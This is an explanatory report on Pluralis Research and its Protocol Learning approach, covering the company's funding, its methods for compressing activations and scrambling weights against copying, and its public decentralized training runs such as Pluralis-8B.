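# Pluralis Research and Protocol Learning

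## The company, its aims and the idea of a jointly owned model

Pluralis Research is a startup that trains language models on many people's computers, linked by the ordinary internet, instead of in a data center. It splits each model so that no contributor holds more than a piece, and it wants the contributors to own the finished model together and earn money when others use it. The company calls this Protocol Learning. On its website in November 2026, it still described the aim as models developed, trained and served by global networks of participants and "owned by the collective". The splitting already works in public training runs, but joint ownership is still a proposal.

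### Founder, staff and money

Alexander Long founded Pluralis and runs it. Long earned a doctorate from the University of New South Wales on memory and sample efficiency in machine learning, according to Metacast's *Decentralizing AI with Pluralis Research* (2025), and then spent more than three years as a researcher at Amazon. In *A Third Path*, Long (2025) dates the start of Pluralis to December 2023 and the first written plan to January 2024. Some accounts give April as the founding date. The project probably came first and the company followed in April 2024, but that is a guess.

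In March 2025 the Pluralis team consisted of Long and seven other computer scientists, all with doctorates or postdoctoral experience, according to Weiss's (2025) Fortune article, *Pluralis raises $7.6 million from prominent investors to take on OpenAI*. The team had grown by July 2026, when *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026), a technical report on the software behind the company's recent public training runs, listed twelve authors, all from Pluralis. Sources disagree about where the company is based. FinSMEs' *Pluralis Research Raises $7.6M in Seed Funding* puts it in Melbourne, while VCBacked's *Pluralis Research*, a company database entry and the weaker source, puts it in New York. Long was hiring in both Australia and the United States in 2025.

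Pluralis's only funding announcement, in March 2025, was for $7.6 million. The investment was led by two venture capital firms, Union Square Ventures (USV) and CoinFund, which invests in cryptocurrency projects. Several smaller funds joined, along with the crypto investor Balaji Srinivasan and Clem Delangue, a cofounder of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Sources differ on what the sum covers. Weiss counted pre-seed and seed money together, while Long and USV describe the whole $7.6 million as a seed round. *Our Investment in Pluralis*, written for CoinFund by Brukhman, Braathen and Sharma, mentions a separate pre-seed investment in 2024 but gives no figure for it. The total is therefore either $7.6 million or that plus an unstated amount. VCBacked lists no later round, which is weak evidence that there was none.

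The investors bought equity with a warrant, which gave them the right to receive cryptocurrency tokens if Pluralis ever issued any. Pluralis had no product at that point, and the investors were backing a research team working on a problem that most specialists thought hopeless.

### Why splitting a model normally needs a data center

A language model is a long calculation that depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The calculation runs through a series of layers, each of which combines the numbers it receives with its own weights and passes the results, called activations, to the next layer. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next word of a text. The software measures the error, then works backward through the layers to calculate the gradients, which give the direction and size of the correction to each weight.

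No single machine can train a large model in a reasonable time, so engineers divide the work among many. In data parallelism, every machine holds a full copy of the model and works on different text. After each step, the machines average their gradients so that the copies stay identical. In pipeline parallelism, each machine holds a different group of consecutive layers, called a stage. Activations travel forward from one stage to the next, and gradients travel back.

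Either way, the machines exchange a great deal of data. The gradients take up about as much space as the weights, which is tens of gigabytes for a model with several billion weights. Avraham and colleagues estimate that one exchange would take tens of minutes over a home connection, while a data center finishes a whole training step in under a second. Pipeline parallelism is also slow over home connections. In their model of 8.6 billion weights, a single passage of 4,096 tokens (word fragments) produces about 671 megabits of activations at every cut. Sending these over a home line at 200 megabits per second takes more than three seconds per cut, before any data comes back. Pluralis Research's *Agora*, an overview of the same software, gives 400 gigabits per second as the low end for data-center links, and at that speed the same transfer takes less than two milliseconds.

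The other difficulty is reliability. Standard training keeps all the machines synchronized, so one missing machine stalls the rest. Avraham and colleagues cite Meta's training of its largest Llama 3 model, which was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days even though a single operator controlled the hardware. Home computers drop out far more often than such hardware fails.

Long recalls that all but one of the researchers he consulted at the start disagreed with him. A senior figure at a leading AI company told a friend that the plan would break "training physics".

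Prime Intellect and Nous Research, two startups that also train models over the internet, put a full copy of the model on each node in their main pretraining runs, whereas Pluralis gives each node a single stage. Clark (2025) reported that Prime Intellect had released a model of 10 billion weights trained in this distributed way and had begun training one of 32 billion. Fortune (2025) reported a $50 million funding round for Nous, more than six times what Pluralis announced. But a full copy limits the model to what each participant's hardware can hold, an objection Long raised when he spoke to Weiss. It also leaves every participant with the finished model, which is central to Long's economic argument.

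### The case for joint ownership

Long begins by objecting that what passes for open-source AI is a handful of rich companies giving away finished weights. Nobody outside Meta, for example, can inspect the data behind its Llama models, alter the training code or take part in making the next version. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (Long, 2024) adds that a frontier model costs hundreds of millions to billions of dollars to train. A company that trails its rivals may give one away to attract developers, but eventually it has to earn the cost back. Ordinary open-source software avoids this problem because its contributors donate time. Training a large model would require them to donate money, and Long said flatly in a September 2024 interview that they won't (The Index Podcast, *AI Governance and Decentralized Training with Alexander Joseph Long*, 2024).

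The best precedent for using volunteers' hardware is Folding@home, in which the public donates computing time to protein research. At its peak, in March 2020, it had more than two million devices and reached 1.2 exaFLOPS, or 1.2 billion billion operations per second. Long compares this with the 350,000 Nvidia H100 chips that Meta planned to own by the end of 2024, which would have a combined theoretical peak of about 350 exaFLOPS. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since Folding@home's is an achieved speed and Meta's is a theoretical maximum at lower numerical precision, but the gap is so wide that a fairer comparison would be unlikely to close it.

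As an example of paid contributors, Long points to Bitcoin. Its miners, who run computers in return for coins, drew about 17 gigawatts on average in 2022, while Meta's 350,000 chips would draw about 0.24 gigawatts. Bitcoin shows that payment can attract hardware on an enormous scale without anyone in charge, but this is the weakest of the comparisons. Bitcoin miners use specialized chips that cannot train a language model, and their machines barely need to communicate with one another, whereas machines training a model must do so constantly.

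Long proposes paying contributors with shares in the model. Each contributor would receive credentials in proportion to the computation they supplied, and anyone wanting to use the model would need them, so contributors could sell access much as companies sell access to their models now. In the March 2025 essay, Long extends the idea to model designers. Someone with a good plan but no capital could offer part ownership to people who supply computing power, and keep a share.

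The network has to keep the full weights from everyone, including its own members, because a data center can run a finished model more cheaply than a scattered network can. If one participant could obtain the full weights, that participant could set up a cheaper service and draw away the customers. The credentials would then be worth nothing, so nobody would have had a reason to contribute. Long calls this the "single compromise" in the scheme, but it is a large one for people who value open-weight models because they can run them privately and alter them without permission.

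Long acknowledges that paying contributors for computation gives them a reason to fake it. A mathematical proof attached to each piece of work would expose fakes, but no method was practical for large models in 2024, partly because the same calculation gives slightly different rounding errors on different machines. The alternative is for contributors to put up a deposit, which they lose if checkers who redo a sample of the work catch them cheating. This deters fraud, but it requires capital from people the scheme was supposed to admit without any.

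Ownership in proportion to computation also favors whoever has the most computing power. Long notes that big data centers could join a run and earn a stake like anybody else, and concedes that larger contributors would have more influence. How widely ownership would spread therefore depends on who takes part.

### What counts as Protocol Learning

Pluralis was using the term by October 2024, in Pluralis Research's *Protocol Learning, Protocol Models and the Great Convergence* (2024). The December 2024 paper gives the technical requirements. Large-scale decentralized training, as Long defines it there, has five properties:

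1. It needs no faster connections between nodes than standard internet service.
2. It can train models much larger than any one node could hold.
3. Nodes can join or leave at will without disrupting training.
4. Training survives even if a fraction of the nodes actively sabotage it, which rules out a master node.
5. Nodes can differ in computing power, bandwidth and latency.

At the time, Long knew of no system that combined all five. Pluralis Research still lists the fourth, defense against hostile participants, as future work in its overview of its software.

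A system with all five characteristics would still only let volunteers train together. Long reserves the term Protocol Model for one with two more: many parties can train it jointly without having to trust one another, and nobody can ever extract the full weights from the network. Elsewhere in the paper the second condition is milder, requiring only that extraction take more computation than training the model again from scratch. The milder condition is the one that matters economically, because nobody has a financial reason to steal a model they could train for less money. The next section examines whether Pluralis's methods meet it.

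The definition of Protocol Learning has since changed. In 2024 it meant training by "incentivized participants", with payment built in. In 2026 Avraham and colleagues use the name for a setup in which each participant holds one stage of the model and no party has the full weights, which they say makes collective ownership possible. A run can meet this newer definition even if no one earns anything.

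In March 2025, Long set out a plan with three steps. Pluralis would first work out how to train a split model over slow connections. It would then start several large runs, attracting contributors by offering them ownership of the results. Finally, market forces would produce a single run beyond the scale of any existing frontier model.

### Free models have kept coming

The premise that events could most easily disprove is that companies will stop giving models away. Long wrote in December 2024 that the practice "is unsustainable and will not continue", but companies were still doing it nearly two years later. *Rewriting Prime Agent in Rust* (Thomas, Müller and Karten, October 2026) described how Prime Intellect rebuilt its coding assistant in two weeks using more than 200 billion tokens from GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model that Prime Intellect serves through its own hosting business.

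That example supports Long in one respect, because a company that did not train the model is running a service on it, and the ownership scheme is meant to stop that leak of value. But the developer still released the weights, so companies evidently have reasons to do so that don't depend on charging for each use. Long himself mentioned one, attracting developers. The prediction had no date, so it may still prove right. Brukhman (2026), in *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race*, argues that China's open models face a structural economic problem that decentralized training could solve. He runs CoinFund and has a financial stake in that outcome.

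Continued free model releases also make it harder for a Protocol Model to compete on price. By Long's reasoning, a data center can serve a model more cheaply than a scattered network can. Any hosting company could therefore use a free model of similar quality to undercut a Protocol Model, without stealing its weights. A Protocol Model has to be better than the best free alternative by enough to cover its higher running costs. Long's essay also argues, without applying the point to Pluralis, that when models become interchangeable, most of the business goes to whoever controls distribution, meaning the large technology companies whose products people already use. That would be an obstacle for a network of contributors, which has no such products.

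Long's worry about concentration has held up better. The Decentralization Research Center's October 2026 survey of alternatives to concentrated AI, based on 36 interviews, found that frontier-scale training remains concentrated, but that the alternatives do not depend on matching the frontier. If so, Long is right about who trains the largest models, but everyone else may not need to pool resources and build a larger one.

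### No shares yet

There is no sign that any payment or ownership scheme has started. The December 2024 paper left the details of the credentials to later work. Three months earlier, Long had told The Index Podcast that Pluralis was still some way from a product, a marketplace or a token. The investors' warrant of March 2025 covered a token that the company had not decided to create. Pluralis Research's *What is Agora?*, as it stood in November 2026, lists three public runs between September 2025 and September 2026 and links to a leaderboard, but mentions neither payment nor ownership shares. The people who lent their machines were apparently volunteers, and Long had argued that volunteers could never supply enough computing power for a frontier model.

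## How a split model is trained over slow connections and kept from being copied

Splitting a model across home computers raises two technical problems. The model's stages have to exchange far less data than usual, and no participant should be able to collect all of them, because a free copy would make the contributors' shares worthless. Pluralis published a method for each problem at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference. *Subspace Networks* (Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2025), first titled "Protocol Models", describes a way to reduce the data exchanged. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2025) describes a method intended to prevent copying.

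### A smaller signal between stages

Copies of a model exchange gradients, which engineers can compress by rounding them or dropping the small ones. Training usually still works despite the errors this introduces. Errors in compressed activations are more harmful, because they carry from one stage into the calculations of every later stage. Ramasinghe and colleagues prove that the accumulated error can grow exponentially with the number of layers. They also tried three standard compression methods on an eight-layer model, aiming to reduce traffic 100-fold, and all three failed.

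Their alternative is to design the model so that there is less to send. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all language models, the signal for each token is a list of d numbers. It starts as an embedding, which encodes the token and its position. Each layer then adds its output to these numbers, so a stage passes on the sum of the embedding and all the layer outputs so far.

The layers make these additions through output matrices, two per layer. A subspace network forces every output matrix W into the form

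W = ZUᵀ

where U is a single matrix with d rows and only k columns, shared by the whole model, and Z differs from one output matrix to the next. Whatever numbers h a layer feeds into W, the result is (hZ)Uᵀ, a mixture of the same k directions. A sum of such mixtures is another mixture of those directions. Without the embeddings, then, k numbers per token describe the running sum exactly, just as one number is enough to locate a point on a known line.

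The embeddings need separate treatment. Forcing them into the same k directions made the model worse, so Ramasinghe and colleagues split the token embeddings into a trainable part inside the subspace and a fixed part, T_fixed, that every machine stores from the start. If X is the signal and PE the position embeddings, the sender transmits

C = (X − PE − T_fixed)U

and the receiver recovers the signal as

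X = CUᵀ + PE + T_fixed.

The recovery is exact because the columns of U are perpendicular and have length one, so multiplying by U and then by Uᵀ leaves anything in the subspace unchanged.

Without compression, the 8.6-billion-weight model would send 4,096 tokens across each cut, with 5,120 numbers per token and 32 bits per number. That is 671 megabits, which takes about 3.4 seconds to send at 200 megabits per second. Compressing it 100-fold leaves about 51 numbers per token, or 6.7 megabits in total, which takes about 0.03 seconds. Bandwidth is then no longer the main obstacle. The delay on internet connections, which Avraham and colleagues put at tens to hundreds of milliseconds per round trip, can easily be longer than the transfer itself.

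Gradients compress the same way. After a later stage calculates the gradient G for the signal it received, the earlier stage passes G back through its output matrices by multiplying it by Wᵀ = UZᵀ. That product uses only GU, so the later stage can send GU instead of G, again with k numbers per token. The rest of G is not zero, but it would only move the output matrices out of the subspace, which the design does not allow.

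That leftover part of the gradient shows which directions outside the subspace would reduce the model's error, so the software accumulates it at the last compressed layer. Every 500 training steps, the software turns U slightly toward those directions and sends the new version to all the layers. The turns are small because abrupt changes can disrupt training.

Ramasinghe and colleagues also had to modify AdamW, a standard optimizer (the rule that converts gradients into weight changes). Unmodified, AdamW scales each weight's change separately, which would pull the output matrices out of the subspace. Keeping the matrices in the subspace takes only about 1% of the time of a forward pass, and the extra embeddings take only about 400 megabytes of memory per machine.

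### Training at 80 megabits per second

Ramasinghe and colleagues compared compressed training on slow links with ordinary training on slow links and on data-center links. The table gives training speeds in tokens per second where they reported them.

| Model | Fast links, uncompressed | Slow links, compressed | Slow links, uncompressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion weights, 80 megabits per second against 100 gigabits | 603 | 592 | 36 |
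| 640 million weights | 22,500 | 22,000 | 871 |
| 8 billion weights, four regions against one | baseline | about equal | 13 times slower |

The 2-billion-weight model had eight layers, each on its own GPU, with k set to 40 out of 4,096 dimensions. The researchers simulated slow links with bandwidth that varied around 80 megabits per second. After 12 hours of training, the compressed model had a perplexity of 23.01 on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, compared with 23.08 for the model on fast links. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

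Pluralis trained the 8-billion-weight model on 64 GPUs in North America, Europe and Asia. It made each of the 32 layers a separate stage and never placed two consecutive stages in the same region, so every handover crossed a long-distance link of 60 to 350 megabits per second. The comparison run kept all its machines in one region, with links of at least 16 gigabits per second. The compressed run learned as quickly as the comparison run, measured in both training steps and hours.

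These are strong results on bandwidth, but they don't cover the rest of Long's requirements. The long-distance run used cloud machines, not volunteers' home computers that might disconnect without notice.

### The cost of the constraint

Ramasinghe and colleagues call their compression lossless, and for the constrained model it is, because the receiver gets the same signal the sender had, apart from rounding. But a model whose output matrices all share a few dozen directions has less freedom than an ordinary one, so it could learn less from the same data even if every transfer were perfect.

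The most direct evidence of the constraint's effect comes from the 640-million-weight model, where it did no visible harm. The researchers trained this model on 12 billion tokens, about the amount that makes the best use of computing power at that size. It reached a perplexity (lower is better) of 12.53 on C4, a large collection of web text, while an unconstrained model trained for the same number of steps reached 12.61. On a collection of books, the figures were 12.67 and 12.79.

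When the researchers held U fixed throughout training, an eight-layer model fell behind one with the periodic adjustments, and the gap still appeared to be growing near the end. Removing the fixed embeddings also slowed learning.

The researchers give a reason to expect the constraint to reduce model quality only slightly. In ordinary models, the output matrices increasingly rely on a few directions during training, and published Llama, Qwen, Olmo and Phi models show the same pattern. But each matrix could favor its own few directions, whereas a subspace network makes them all share one set. The researchers' proof shows that constrained training converges to a stationary point, where small changes no longer help, but not that this point is as good as the one an unconstrained model would reach.

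So the constraint probably does little harm at the sizes they tested. It is unknown whether that holds for a frontier model trained on trillions of tokens.

### Pieces that stop fitting together

A participant who is given only one stage at a time could still collect the whole model by repeatedly leaving the run, rejoining under a new name, and keeping a copy of each stage they were assigned. Training and serving a large model take so long that even someone with a small share of the machines would probably succeed eventually.

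Long and colleagues propose a defense that keeps changing the stages so that pieces copied at different times don't work together. Suppose the first stage ends with a matrix A and the second begins with a matrix B, so that the model's behavior depends on their product, AB. The two stages share a random invertible matrix T. The first replaces A with AT, the second replaces B with T⁻¹B, and both delete T. The product is still AB, because T and T⁻¹ cancel.

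Here is a small case, with semicolons separating the rows:

- Before the change, A = [1 2; 3 4] and B = [2 0; 1 1], so AB = [4 2; 10 4].
- With T = [0 −1; 1 0], the new matrices are AT = [2 −1; 4 −3] and T⁻¹B = [1 1; −2 0]. Their product is again [4 2; 10 4].
- A thief who copied the old A and the new T⁻¹B gets [−3 1; −5 3], which is wrong.

The mismatch gets harder to undo with each change, because a thief who missed several changes would need the product of all the missing matrices.

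A real transformer is harder to disguise than two matrices. Its running sum bypasses the layers' main calculations, so Long and colleagues insert an extra matrix on that bypass. This matrix depends on the changes at both ends of the stage. That ties each stage to both its neighbors, so a thief needs all the stages from almost the same moment. Other extra matrices keep the normalization steps, which rescale the signal, working correctly.

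To check that the changes don't damage a model, Long and colleagues applied 10,000 of them to Qwen 2.5 with 0.5 billion weights and Llama 3.2 with 1 billion. At 32-bit precision, perplexity changed by less than 0.01. At 16 bits, rounding errors built up until the models became unusable, but keeping a high-precision copy on disk and applying the changes there prevented this. With a change every 30 seconds, serving the 1-billion-weight model took about 3% longer and used 0.1% more bandwidth and 10% more GPU memory.

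They also trained three sizes of GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, on 1.9 billion tokens. With the changes, the final losses (prediction errors) were 3.27, 3.26 and 3.17, compared with 3.28, 3.26 and 3.16 without them, and training took 1.6% longer. Those figures are for orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect the signal without stretching it. Matrices that stretched it more than slightly made training worse. All of these experiments simulated the network on a single machine, so the overheads on real connections could differ.

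### What a thief or a coalition could still do

A thief with a full set of mismatched pieces could try to repair them by further training. Long and colleagues tested this on the 1-billion-weight Llama model and on a version they had trained themselves. The mismatched models started with perplexities above 60,000, about as bad as random weights. Reducing their perplexity to 20 took at least 60% of the computation needed to reach 20 from scratch.

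That falls short of even the milder definition of a Protocol Model, which requires extraction to take more computation than training again. Long and colleagues reasonably argue that even 10% of the cost of a very large model would probably be out of reach for an individual or a small group. But a rival company that could afford the full training run might save up to 40% by starting from stolen pieces. Long and colleagues also got the 60% figure from the repair methods they tried on one small model, so a better method might need less.

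Collusion is the more serious weakness. Pieces taken at the same moment always fit together, so a group that holds a copy of every stage at once has the complete model despite the random changes. So does a company that runs its own machine at every stage.

Long and colleagues assume that most participants are honest and that any attacker controls only a small fraction of the machines. Their formula suggests that an honest majority is far from enough. Pieces taken within three consecutive changes can still be matched, so a group could copy the model if it received every stage within such a window. With 32 stages and ten copies of each, a group with 1% of the machines has about a one in five billion billion chance of doing so. With 10% of the machines, the chance is about one in four. More copies of each stage also raise the risk, which is a problem for a network meant to grow by adding them.

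These figures assume that the network reassigns machines at random after every change. Long and colleagues propose keeping each machine at its stage and making newcomers wait, which would considerably reduce the chance of the model being copied. But the protection depends on knowing how many machines one party controls, and participants can hide that by using several identities. It also depends on machines deleting each random matrix after use, which is hard to verify on someone else's computer.

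Neither paper tests the two methods together, and the papers use different optimizers. Subspace networks rely on a modified AdamW, which keeps a running average of squared gradients. Squaring removes the gradients' signs, so the software cannot convert that average when the matrices change. Long and colleagues therefore trained with Muon, a newer optimizer that doesn't need the average.

### Low-rank weights under Muon

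Weight matrices trained with Muon can rely mainly on a few directions, even though Muon spreads each update evenly over all of them. Muon may therefore suit subspace networks better than its updates suggest. *NuMuon* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) reports this structure in a 0.6-billion-weight model, though the matrices relied on somewhat more directions than under AdamW. The published weights of Kimi-K2 and Moonlight, two much larger models trained with Muon, have the same structure.

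Pluralis Research links this finding to subspace networks in its summary, but the finding supports them only indirectly. Dolatabadi and colleagues measured how well finished weights compress. They did not test whether stages can exchange less data or whether different matrices share the same directions.

Their modified optimizer, NuMuon, limits each update to the strongest directions so that the finished model will compress better. A 1.8-billion-weight Llama-style model reached a perplexity of 17.56 with NuMuon, which was worse than 15.39 with plain Muon but better than 18.75 with AdamW. In the smaller model, restricting updates to 5% of the directions throughout training raised perplexity from 19.20 to 29.13. Subspace networks use a different restriction, but this result suggests that a matrix can favor a few directions and still need the others.

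### Adapting models that already exist

A subspace network needs its shared basis built in, so the method is hard to apply to an open-weight model that someone else has already trained. *Communication-Efficient LLM Adaptation over Decentralized GPU Meshes* (Ramasinghe, Siriwardhana and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by keeping the model's architecture unchanged and sending only a random 5% of the activations. The sender and receiver generate the same random pattern from a shared formula, so they don't have to transmit which positions they kept. The gradients sent back use the same positions.

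Training on so little of the signal makes a model much worse if nothing corrects for it. A 1-billion-weight Llama model trained this way solved 7.2% of the problems on HumanEval, a programming test, against 17.7% after ordinary training. Ramasinghe and colleagues therefore reserve one of the eight copies of the pipeline for occasional passes with the full signal. The gradients from that copy arrive 20 to 25 steps late, too stale to use directly, but they show which directions of change keep recurring. The optimizer weakens the parts of the noisy gradients that don't fit those directions. With this correction, the HumanEval score rose to 20.7%.

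The main test used data-center GPUs with every link throttled to 200 megabits per second. Compressing the traffic both between stages and between copies of each stage raised throughput from 1,100 to 46,500 tokens per second, about 42 times. Compressing only one of the two gave a gain of 1.4 or 3.3 times, depending on which was compressed.

Pluralis Research says the method matches uncompressed training. This is roughly true on average, but the compressed model scored lower on seven of the 14 tests and higher on the rest. The biggest drop was in answering questions about long stories, from 0.699 to 0.557. In a longer training sequence of about 60 billion tokens, the compressed model scored 0.41 on following instructions, against 0.46 for the uncompressed model.

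Ramasinghe and colleagues tested the method on models of 1 to 8 billion weights. They do not claim that it works for training from scratch, where their analysis predicts no benefit because the useful directions shift too quickly for late gradients to help. The method would let a scattered group customize a good free model without first paying to train one. But anyone can download that starting model, so the group could keep only its own improvements exclusive, even with perfect protection against copying.

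## The public training runs and who controlled them

Most of the experiments in Pluralis's papers ran on machines the researchers controlled. In the company's public runs, outsiders join with their own hardware, which may be slow or disconnect without warning. Pluralis has completed three of these runs. Pluralis-8B, which processed the most text, trained a model with 8.6 billion weights over 40 days in May and June 2026. Training worked well despite unreliable machines, but Pluralis ran so much of the system itself that the run provides little evidence about whether a network could train a model without a company in charge.

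### One passage's route through the model

Since 2026, the public runs have used software called Agora, which has two main kinds of program. A worker runs on a machine with a GPU and holds one stage of the model. A trainer reads the training text and carries data between workers, so it holds no weights and needs no GPU. Pluralis-8B had seven stages, each with copies on several workers.

A trainer sends a passage of 4,096 tokens to a worker at the first stage. That worker runs its layers and returns the activations, which the subspace design compresses 100-fold. The trainer keeps a copy of the activations and forwards them to a worker at the second stage, and so on until a worker at the seventh stage calculates the loss (the prediction error). The trainer then contacts the same seven workers in reverse order. Each worker repeats its earlier calculation, because it stored nothing from the first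 pass, then calculates the gradients for its own weights and returns the gradient that the previous stage needs.

At each stage, the trainer picks the worker with the lightest load for its speed, so fast machines get more passages and unresponsive ones get none. Each trainer handles one passage at a time, so a single trainer would leave six stages idle. Pluralis-8B therefore ran about 745 trainers at once.

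Workers accumulate gradients until their stage as a whole has processed 2,048 passages, or about 8.4 million tokens. Each worker then adjusts its weights using only the gradients it calculated itself. In Pluralis-8B, one such step took about 50 seconds.

### Averaging 5% of the weights at a time

The copies of a stage drift apart because each worker follows its own gradients. In Node0-7.5B, the first public run, workers averaged their gradients at every step, as in a data center, but first compressed them 64-fold. Snewin reports in *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack* that these exchanges often failed, and that at times a node could average with only 10% of its peers.

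Gradients are hard to exchange over slow connections because each one applies only to the step that produced it, and the next may be very different. Workers have to finish the exchange before taking the step, so one slow connection delays the whole stage. Weights change only slightly at each step, so an average of the weights from a few steps ago is still useful, and workers can calculate it in the background while they keep training.

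Agora uses this approach under the name asynchronous SPARTA. Every 20 steps, the workers at a stage average a different 5% of their weights. Covering all the weights takes 20 rounds, or 400 steps, which was about five and a half hours in Pluralis-8B. According to Pluralis' *Memory & Communication*, each middle-stage worker sends 181 megabytes per round, which takes about seven seconds at 200 megabits per second.

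Workers keep training during a round, so Agora updates each worker's current weights by adding the difference between the average and the values the worker sent. Overwriting the weights with the average would erase the worker's latest progress. For example, if a worker sent 1.00 for one weight, the average is 0.96, and the worker has meanwhile trained the weight to 1.03, the new value is 1.03 + (0.96 − 1.00) = 0.99.

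Drift is also why a passage has to return through the same workers. A different copy of the stage would have slightly different weights, so its gradients would not match the original calculation. In a test on a model with 1 billion weights, Avraham and colleagues let passages return through any copy, and the loss was about 0.4 higher after 8,000 steps.

Averaging every 20 steps may not have been often enough. In snapshots of Pluralis-8B taken 500 steps apart, the copies of a stage differed from one another by slightly more than their average had moved between snapshots. Avraham and colleagues suggest that averaging every 10 steps could help, and Pluralis' *Training Architecture*, which describes a newer version of Agora, gives an interval of five steps.

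A node that joins during training downloads its stage from a stored copy that is already out of date, so its weights would set the average back if they counted immediately. In Pluralis-8B, a new node first spent 400 steps receiving averages without processing any text. It then processed passages for 100 steps to bring its optimizer up to date, with its weights still excluded from the average. The process took about seven hours. Avraham and colleagues saw no significant jumps in loss when new nodes' weights began to count.

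### Three public runs

Pluralis Research lists the completed runs as follows.

| Run | Date | Tokens | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Node0-7.5B | September 2025 | 36.6 billion | First public run with subspace networks |
| Pluralis-8B | May to June 2026 | 531.8 billion | Background averaging of weights |
| Pluralis-13B | September 2026 | 62.4 billion | Direct routing between workers and a central directory |

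More than 1,700 consumer GPUs took part in the Node0-7.5B run, by Snewin's count. Trainers initially gave work to new machines first, to measure their speed, so slow machines that kept joining and leaving held up everyone else. Moving new machines to the back of the queue solved the problem.

Pluralis-8B involved fewer machines but processed about 14 times as much text. Avraham and colleagues report a total of 500 billion tokens, while the website lists 531.8 billion. The lower figure fits the run's length, since 60,000 steps of 8.4 million tokens come to about 503 billion. The reason for the website's higher figure is unclear.

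For the first 5,000 steps, only Pluralis nodes took part. The company then opened the run to anyone whose machine had at least 24 gigabytes of GPU memory, 80 gigabytes of RAM and a download speed of 200 megabits per second, with a network delay of no more than 80 milliseconds. It accepted consumer and workstation GPUs and one data-center model, the L40S. In all, 176 operators contributed 330 nodes, which joined 669 times and left 607 times.

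Pluralis limited the run to about 60 contributor nodes at a time, and the places filled within two days. Of the 612 internet addresses that tried to join, 208 got in, typically after waiting several hours. Adding more copies of a stage slows the averaging and raises the risk of failures, so Agora cannot simply accept every machine that people offer.

Many of these machines were not ordinary home computers. Half had more than 504 gigabytes of memory, and 35% of the contributor nodes online by late June used L40S GPUs. Pluralis Research says its runs combine home GPUs with machines from cloud providers and GPU rental marketplaces. Pluralis-8B shows that training can work across scattered, mismatched machines with many owners, but it is weaker evidence that training can work on home computers alone.

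The run settled at about 170,000 tokens per second and performed 3.08 × 10²² FLOP. It processed 4.2 tokens for every trillion operations its GPUs could theoretically perform, which is 63% of the efficiency of a cluster of Nvidia H100 chips training a Llama model of similar size. GPUs at the middle stages, where contributors worked, were busy 42% to 50% of the time, compared with 87% at the first stage and 81% at the last. Part of that gap came from spare capacity that Pluralis kept at the middle stages in case contributors left.

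Bandwidth above the 200-megabit minimum did not affect how much work a node did. Nodes with the longest network delays processed about 40% fewer passages than those with the shortest, but they also tended to have weaker GPUs, so delay explains only part of the difference.

Avraham and colleagues argue that slow connections should matter less for larger models. With d numbers per token, as before, the calculation within a stage grows roughly with d², while the data sent between stages grows only with d, so doubling d halves the bandwidth needed per unit of computation. However, larger stages take newcomers longer to download, and splitting a model into more stages adds trips across the network. The largest model in these runs, at 13 billion weights, is too small to test this argument at frontier scale.

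It is unclear whether another run was under way in November 2026. Pluralis' *Running Agora* still gave instructions for joining, but the company listed only finished runs. The instructions offered participants points for computation and time connected, but did not link the points to payment or ownership.

### How well Pluralis-8B learned

Pluralis-8B finished with a training loss of 2.41. To check whether the scattered hardware had worsened this result, Avraham and colleagues trained a reference model on a dedicated cluster with reliable connections, using the same subspace design and the same averaging of 5% of the weights. Its loss was slightly lower. Because the two models shared a design, this small gap reflects the effects of decentralized execution, meaning uneven machines, missed averages and sudden departures. The comparison does not show whether an ordinary model of the same size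 would have learned more from the same text.

The reference run lasted 27,000 steps, so the comparison covers less than half of the public run. It excludes the most visible disturbance, around step 40,000, when many contributor nodes left at once. The loss recovered within a few thousand steps without anyone intervening.

Pluralis-8B also stopped well short of its planned length. The training schedule had 154,900 steps, enough to use all 1.3 trillion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. The full schedule would have gradually lowered the learning rate, which controls the size of each weight change, almost to zero, but at step 60,000 the rate was still about 63% of its peak. Models usually improve as the rate falls, so a completed run would probably have reached a lower loss.

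Avraham and colleagues aimed to test the system rather than produce a leading model, and they report no benchmark scores. Pluralis's public dashboard had a place for scores but showed none around the time contributors joined. The company has published Agora's code but does not appear to have released the model's weights. Without scores or weights, outsiders cannot tell how Pluralis-8B compares with open-weight models of its size.

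### How much failure training can absorb

In Pluralis-8B, nearly all the weights that workers sent for averaging arrived, but contributor nodes often failed to get part of the result back in time. When this happened, they kept their own values for that part and continued training.

To find out how many worker failures the training could tolerate, Avraham and colleagues deliberately made workers hang or crash during averaging in a model with 1 billion weights. Learning slowed markedly while fewer than about 85% of the expected workers were completing each round, and recovered once the faulty workers were gone. This threshold is a rough guide, because it comes from a single run in which the failure rate kept changing. The experiment led to a rule that a worker shuts itself down after failing two of its last three rounds.

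Differences in worker speed did less harm. In another test, the fastest workers processed about ten times as many passages as the slowest, but the model learned about as quickly as one trained on evenly matched machines. When 36 workers with 80-millisecond network delays joined, seven shut down after repeated failures, and learning slowed only temporarily.

These tests covered workers that stop responding, not workers that send false results. Pluralis Research still lists defense against deliberate sabotage as future work. For now, an open run depends heavily on whoever decides which machines may join, which in Pluralis-8B was the company.

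### Pluralis held every stage

Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that the run "was not decentralized and required specific Pluralis nodes".

| Stage | Pluralis nodes | Contributor nodes | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8 | none | 1.37 billion |
| Each of five middle stages | 4 | about 12 | 0.91 billion |
| Last | 16 | none | 2.73 billion |

Contributors never held the first or last stage, which together contain about 47% of the weights, so they could not have assembled the full model even by leaving and rejoining until they had seen every middle stage. Pluralis had at least four copies of every stage and could assemble the full model at any time. Avraham and colleagues write that "no single party ever possesses the full weights", which was true of individual machines and outside participants but not of Pluralis.

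The protection against copying came from keeping contributors out of two stages, apparently not from the random changes described in *Unextractable Protocol Models*. The run's published configuration does not include those changes, and the run used AdamW, an optimizer that does not work with them.

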